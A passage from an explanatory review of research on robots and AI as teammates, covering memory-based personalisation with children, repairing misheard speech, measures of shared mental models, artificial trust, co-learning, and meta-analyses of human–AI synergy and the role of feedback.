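| Familiarity of the conversation (median, out of 5) | 4.67 | 4.33 | No |
| Similarity to the robot (median, out of 5) | 3.75 | 3.38 | No |

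The children with the remembering robot stayed keen to continue while the others became less willing, but the difference in how the two groups changed over the five sessions was not quite significant (p = 0.07). Closeness dropped in both groups between the third and last sessions, but less among children with the remembering robot. Children did not tell the remembering robot more about themselves, as measured by the length of their answers to open questions. Ligthart and colleagues suspect that questions such as why chilli pepper was a child's favourite topping invited short factual replies.

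The children also smiled more when Hero referred to something they had told it. On average, 36% smiled, compared with 6% at the generic alternative. For the greeting, 44% smiled at a dance move they had helped to invent and 14% at a wave, but the dance move is more fun even if the robot remembers nothing else. One coder rated all the reactions. Each child got either all eight memory features or none, so the study cannot show which ones kept the children interested.

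The effect may persist after a long gap. In *Back to School* (Ligthart, De Droog and colleagues, 2024), 113 children practised maths with a robot tutor for three sessions and returned for a fourth after nine months. Personalisation helped to sustain the relationship. This is useful for a tutor or a hospital companion, but Hila's warning about emotional dependency applies too, because a toy company could use the same techniques to keep children coming back.

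### Mishearing, false memories and repair

The robot Hero gave children two attempts to answer each question aloud. If it recognised neither, it listed some possible answers and the child chose one by pressing a button on the robot's foot. Hero asked 2,094 questions over the five sessions. It recognised a spoken answer to 82% of them, the button resolved 94% of the rest, and fewer than 1% of all questions ended without a recognised answer.

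A recognised answer can still be wrong, though. If Hero heard "panda" when the child had said something else, it would store the mistake and might bring up pandas a week later, which would at least give the child a chance to notice.

Leolani's errors sometimes showed in its next question. In one of the 2022 conversations, a student mentioned liking "convos". The robot failed to work out what sort of thing a convo was, and soon asked, "Has convos work at institution?" The student replied with a statement about their own job. The odd question made the error easy to spot, but the same error might go unnoticed if it led to a sensible-sounding question.

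Correcting a robot can also create a false memory. In an example from the 2018 paper, Leolani tells Bram that it has just seen a cat, and he says it was a rabbit. The robot relabels the image. If it sees the animal again, it says "rabbit" even when its vision software gives "cat" a higher score. Later, Selene asks whether it has ever seen a cat, and it says no. If Bram was joking, the robot has a false memory and repeats it to someone who wasn't there. Leolani could avoid this by treating Bram's correction as one source's view alongside another, as it does with Selene's remark about laughing.

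Wrongly assumed common ground is harder to detect, because the listener may have heard every word correctly. Friends often mention people by first name, assuming the listener knows them. To study this problem, Kruijt and Vossen, in *The Role of Common Ground for Referential Expressions in Social Dialogues*, reorganised dialogue from the TV series *Friends*, separating people in the main characters' inner circle from outsiders. They expect that software will need to know who belongs to the inner circle to work out whom a speaker means. If a speaker mentions Carla, a robot without that knowledge could pick the wrong Carla or take the slower but safer option of asking who she is.

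*What Can You Say to a Robot?* (Reimann, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025), which the centre partly funded, compared ways for a robot to deal with misheard speech. The researchers recruited 120 people in Sweden to order food from a robot waiter and analysed the results for 113. One version of the robot only apologised and asked again. Another told the customer what it had understood, for instance that it had heard "Mirchi" when it needed the number of guests. A third explained at the start what it could do, warned that it might mishear, and asked people to repeat themselves if it did.

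After one conversation, people had enjoyed the robot that gave the warning more than the one that only apologised (3.93 against 3.34 out of 5) and were more willing to use it again (4.00 against 3.48). Ease of use and trust in its performance did not differ significantly. Explaining errors as they happened was not significantly better than apologising. This may be because customers heard these explanations only when the robot detected a problem, so a smooth conversation would have seemed much the same in both versions. The robot would also miss any misheard speech that its recogniser transcribed with high confidence.

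### What language models replace

GPT-4 wrote the waiter's replies. Leolani used hand-written rules to produce replies, and Hero used the writers' templates. Other software still recognised the waiter's speech and sorted each remark into one of four types, such as ordering or asking for a repair. A language model could probably replace much of that software too, along with the 12-rule grammar that failed on "convos".

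Kruijt used custom-built models instead of a large language model because he wanted to control and explain the robot's choices. That makes sense for an experiment on how people and robots settle on names, but it is a weaker argument for a product, where the user may care more about being understood.

Memory is still useful. *Not Forgotten* (2026), from outside the centre, combines a language model with a memory of specific past encounters in a humanoid robot head. It cites an experiment in which a robot with such a memory increased people's engagement over several sessions more than a robot without one. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), a survey of language-model agents, describes a move from simple lists of memories to knowledge graphs, which allow more precise recall. But it reports that ENGRAM, a system that only sorts memories into three types, performed about as well as more complex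 systems.

A robot may therefore not need an elaborate graph to remember that a child likes pandas. A stronger argument for Leolani's design is that it keeps track of sources. If two carers disagree about whether a patient has taken her pills, the robot should be able to report who said what, when, and how sure they were. A language model can use this record to answer in ordinary English, and a carer can check the answer against the record.

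## Coordinating the work and testing the team

A robot that perfectly remembers what its teammates told it can still get in their way if it wrongly predicts what they will do next. Shared mental models prevent many of these problems, but engineers need a way to measure them in order to build agents that maintain them.

### Measuring what teammates share

Jonker and two colleagues proposed a formal definition in 2010, nine years before the centre's grant. They begin with a list of questions that matter for the job, such as where the victims are and who is going to fetch them. Jonker, van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2011), in *Compositionality of Team Mental Models in Relation to Sharedness and Team Performance*, build on this definition. Team members share a model to the extent θ, a number between 0 and 1, if two conditions hold:

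1. Every member has an answer to every question.
2. Each member's answers agree with the model at least to the extent θ.

The 2011 paper divides the model into parts and gives each part a weight for how much it matters to the team's performance. The weights add up to 1, and the overall score is

U = w₁ · U₁ + w₂ · U₂ + …

where U₁ is the highest θ that the team reaches on the first part, and w₁ is the weight of that part.

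In an invented example, a firefighter called Sanne and a search robot work in a collapsed building. The model is the map and plan on their commander's tablet.

| Part of the model | Sanne's answers that agree | Robot's answers that agree | Shared to the extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where things are (10 questions) | 9 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Who will do what next (5 questions) | 2 | 5 | 0.4 |

Both members have to reach θ, so the lower of the two results counts. If intentions matter three times as much as locations, the overall score is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5. A radio call that corrects two of Sanne's answers about intentions would raise the score to 0.8, while one that corrects both of the robot's mistakes about locations would raise it only to 0.525, so the first call is the better use of a busy channel.

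Under this definition, a robot that guesses can do better than one that has no answer, because a wrong answer lowers the score but a missing answer breaks the first condition. The score also measures agreement rather than accuracy. If the plan, Sanne and the robot all list the staircase as safe, they score perfectly on that question even if the staircase is about to collapse.

Choosing the questions is also difficult. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review of the field, points out that researchers can measure only what they think to ask about, and that a question can change the mental model it is meant to measure. For example, asking an operator how far she can trust an AI may make her more sceptical of it. The review concludes that the field still lacks effective ways to measure shared mental models between people and AI.

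### Why teammates should not share everything

Full agreement would take a great deal of communication, much of it useless. Jonker and colleagues note, for example, that a firefighter does not need to know the details of the injuries an ambulance crew is treating. In their short 2014 paper *Context-Sensitive Sharedness Criteria for Teamwork*, Harbers, Jonker and van Riemsdijk add that people who think too much alike may stop questioning each other's ideas. In a hostile setting, a captured team member can also reveal whatever she knows.

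Harbers and her co-authors therefore want experts in each field to specify how much knowledge a team should share, what kind, and among whom. One rule might require everyone to agree on at least 90% of intentions, but only the two leaders to know what each member can do. Another might require a minimum number of people to know each critical fact, so that the team can cope with losing a member.

Jonker and colleagues tested selective sharing in a pilot experiment with software agents. Three agents had to collect six coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. They could see only the blocks in the room they were in and could not see each other, and only one could enter a room at a time. The researchers compared four teams. One did not communicate, one shared what its members saw, one shared what they intended to do, and one shared both. Each team did the task once with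 some colours repeated in the sequence and once with six different colours.

The team that shared both kinds of information was fastest in both versions. Sharing only one kind helped when colours were repeated, and which kind made little difference. With six different colours, sharing only one kind was no better than sharing nothing. The researchers suggest that two agents who fetch the same colour by mistake waste less effort if the team needs that colour twice.

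They conclude that the value of sharing a particular kind of knowledge depends on the situation. The pilot supports this, but it is weak evidence against sharing everything, because the team that shared the most finished first. Unlike people, its members also always told the truth, believed everything they heard and never got tired of reading messages.

More recent work with language-model agents gives better reason for restraint. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, by Lindley, Burlin and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2026), cites a finding that files of background information raised the cost of running agents without generally improving their success. The paper also describes how shared understanding drifts. For example, an agent can keep following a plan in the team's files after the people have stopped treating it as current. Lindley and colleagues recommend rebuilding the shared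 understanding when a misunderstanding would have serious consequences. In the example above, this would mean checking the commander's plan again before anyone uses the staircase, even if Sanne and the robot agreed on it an hour ago.

### Deciding whom to rely on

The robot can't determine whether Sanne will manage to clear the next room from her intention alone. Carolina Centeio Jorge, who took her doctorate at Delft in 2026 under Jonker and Neerincx, studied how an agent could estimate this. She calls the estimate "artificial trust" to distinguish it from people's trust in machines.

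Centeio Jorge, Tielman and Jonker define artificial trust in *Assessing Artificial Trust in Human-Agent Teams* as an agent's beliefs about a person's competence and willingness. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that models of trust from the social and cognitive sciences already made this distinction. ToMA's agent doctor can trust a colleague because of her role, but artificial trust concerns a particular person and task. The agent cannot observe competence or willingness directly, so it has to infer them from cues in the person's behaviour.

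Suppose Sanne keeps walking past a room full of heavy rubble. If she can't shift it, the robot should offer help. If she dislikes the job, the robot could take that room and leave her another. If she has a good reason to do the nearer rooms first, the robot should probably leave her alone.

Psychologists often break trustworthiness down into ability, benevolence and integrity. In *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?*, Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman explored whether an agent could also use these three qualities to judge its human teammates. In her dissertation, *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), Centeio Jorge argues that a fixed list of traits is too narrow. If a task only requires someone to be somewhere on time, punctuality may be the only trait that matters. Her research suggests that people often choose tasks by weighing the reward against the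 effort and time. She also recommends simply asking people what they can do and what they would like to do.

In one of her experiments, people wanted a robot to consider their willingness to do a task when it divided up the work, but only when the situation was not critical. In urgent or high-stakes work, they cared most about efficiency. Centeio Jorge still thinks attention to willingness may make collaboration more sustainable. A rescue robot might therefore follow Sanne's preferences during the clean-up but ignore them while people are trapped.

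An agent could get these estimates badly wrong without noticing. Dutch doctoral candidates defend a list of propositions along with their dissertation, and one of Centeio Jorge's is that models of human behaviour have no ground truth. The robot can see whether Sanne cleared the room, but nobody can give it the correct value for her willingness. Its mistakes may also be self-confirming, because if it rates her as bad at a task and stops giving her that task, it will never see her do it well. Another proposition is that an agent's trust in a person affects the person's trust in the agent, so Sanne might respond by relying on the robot less. Centeio Jorge warns that misuse of such estimates could harm people or undermine their autonomy, and is especially worried about military uses.

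### Learning to work together

New teammates usually improve with practice, as they get to know the task and each other. Researchers at Delft and TNO, a Dutch organisation for applied research, call this "co-learning" when one of the teammates is an AI. Some co-learning happens by itself. For example, if a robot stops its own work to help a struggling partner, the partner may learn to count on it next time. In earlier experiments, Emma van Zoelen, Karel van den Bosch and Neerincx found that people and robots generally needed several interactions before they began to adapt.

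Researchers can also design situations that prompt the learning. For example, when one partner gets stuck because it lacks some knowledge, the other asks it to explain what it is doing, and the explanation exposes the gap. The Delft and TNO group calls such exercises "learning design patterns". In an experiment published in 2022, the exercises helped people understand their robot partner but did not make the collaboration more fluent or improve the team's performance. The researchers observed that people tended to treat the robot as a tool and did not realise that time spent on learning would help the team.

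In *Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams*, Van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues (2025) tried again with a task that made cooperation more worthwhile. A person and a robot searched a simulated earthquake area for victims and brought them to a command post. The researchers deliberately left gaps in both partners' knowledge. Some situations created a "hard interdependency", where one partner could not do the task without the other, and others created a soft one, where a partner could manage alone but would do much better with help. Only some teams had the learning exercises.

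People liked the robot more than in the earlier study, interacted with it more and showed more commitment, but this comparison is loose because the task and the robot had also changed. Within the experiment, people who had the exercises learned more about the task and understood the robot better than those who did not, but once again their teams did not perform better.

This result does not fit the expectation that better mutual understanding produces better teamwork. The people may have needed more time to use their knowledge. The exercises may also have increased agreement on parts of the model that have little weight in Jonker's formula. The researchers could test either explanation more easily by measuring agreement on each question and keeping the teams together for longer.

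So far the group has studied only what the human learns, although its definition of co-learning includes both partners. Mirsky and colleagues argue that tests of co-learning should measure changes in both partners and check whether people keep their new knowledge and skills after the agent is gone.

### Comparing the team with its best member

None of these measures shows whether the team was worth forming. To find out, researchers can compare the team with the person working alone and the AI working alone. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 80% of cases correctly, an AI system 88%, and the two together 85%. The AI has helped the doctor, which researchers call augmentation. But the team has no synergy, because the AI does better alone.

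Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pool experiments that make such comparisons and present the results alongside those of a similar analysis they published in 2024. They express differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, a g of about 0.5 is a medium effect.

The 2024 analysis covered 370 comparisons from 74 studies, mostly of non-generative AI. Human-AI teams did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). Teams outperformed their better member when that was the human, and did worse than their better member when it was the AI. A plausible reason is that someone who is good at a task can tell when to ignore the AI, while someone who is worse at it will sometimes overrule a correct answer.

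The 2026 analysis covers only generative AI, and almost all of its studies are new. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. By 26 October, the analysis included 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Again, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because fewer than one in ten comparisons also tested the AI alone.

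Results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular team. Teams in which the human and the AI handled different subtasks had better results compared with both the human alone (p = 0.005) and the better partner (p = 0.031). This is encouraging for a centre that studies how to allocate tasks, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these comparisons are exploratory. Experiments with a division of labour may also differ in other ways, such as having tasks that are easier to split.

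### The missing feedback

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the 2024 verdict was too pessimistic. The team, led from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, went back to the same 74 studies and found that most gave people no chance to learn. In the typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice, and were never told the right answers. Only ten studies included such feedback, and none compared people who received it with people who did not.

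Berger and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate how synergy differed between studies with and without feedback. They also looked separately at studies in which the AI explained its output, which make up the last two rows here:

| Conditions | Comparisons | Average synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
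| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Explanations were associated with clear losses when people never found out whether the AI had been right, and with gains on average when they did. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can learn from the outcomes how reliable the AI is. Without feedback, a convincing explanation may make people more likely to accept a wrong answer.

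The difference between the last two rows is fairly strong evidence that feedback matters when the AI explains itself. The evidence for synergy is much weaker, because it comes from 24 comparisons and the interval includes zero. Studies that gave feedback may also have differed in other ways, although the direction of the result held when the researchers adjusted for each of 12 other features in turn. The researchers say that only experiments that vary the feedback can establish the cause.

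The studies may also have underestimated the benefit, because most report average performance over the whole session, which combines people's first attempts with what they do after learning. In three studies with more detailed data, people learned over time to follow a better-performing AI, provided they had informative signals to learn from.

It is less clear how far this applies to chatbots. Stefan Herzog, one of the two lead researchers, says in a press release about the paper, Max Planck Neuroscience's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), that chatbots could offer personal explanations and feedback. But he cautions that a chatbot's answer can be wrong, so it is no substitute for finding out what was correct. He also worries that people who hand over mental work will learn less.

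Some experimental evidence supports his worry. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. AI help improved people's results while they had it. But after about ten minutes of help, those who lost it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never used it. A team can therefore perform well while its human member becomes less able to catch the AI's mistakes.

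### What this means for the centre's designs

The pooled experiments are a weak test of what the centre proposes. A single session of 30 cases gives an agent little time to model its partner and the partner little reason to learn how the agent works. The poor average results therefore do not show that an agent with theory of mind or artificial trust would fail, but they do mean the centre cannot assume it would succeed, especially where the AI is already better than the human at the whole task.

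Berger's findings suggest that ToMA's agent doctor, which follows a rule to persuade a colleague who trusts it, should also show her how its earlier diagnoses turned out, so that she can judge when to be persuaded. This is hard in medicine, where the outcome may take weeks to arrive or never become clear, and Berger and colleagues note that delayed or noisy feedback hinders learning. A rescue team, by contrast, finds out much sooner whether a victim was in the room.

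The synergy test works well for the centre's diagnosis example, where either the doctor or the AI could make the diagnosis alone. It is too easy to pass when a task has a hard interdependency. If Sanne cannot get through a gap and the robot cannot carry a victim, each scores zero alone, and any rescue counts as synergy. It would be fairer to compare this team with two firefighters, or with Sanne and a robot that she steers by remote control.

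If a hospital keeps a doctor in charge for accountability, it should still test the AI alone to find out how much accuracy it may be giving up.
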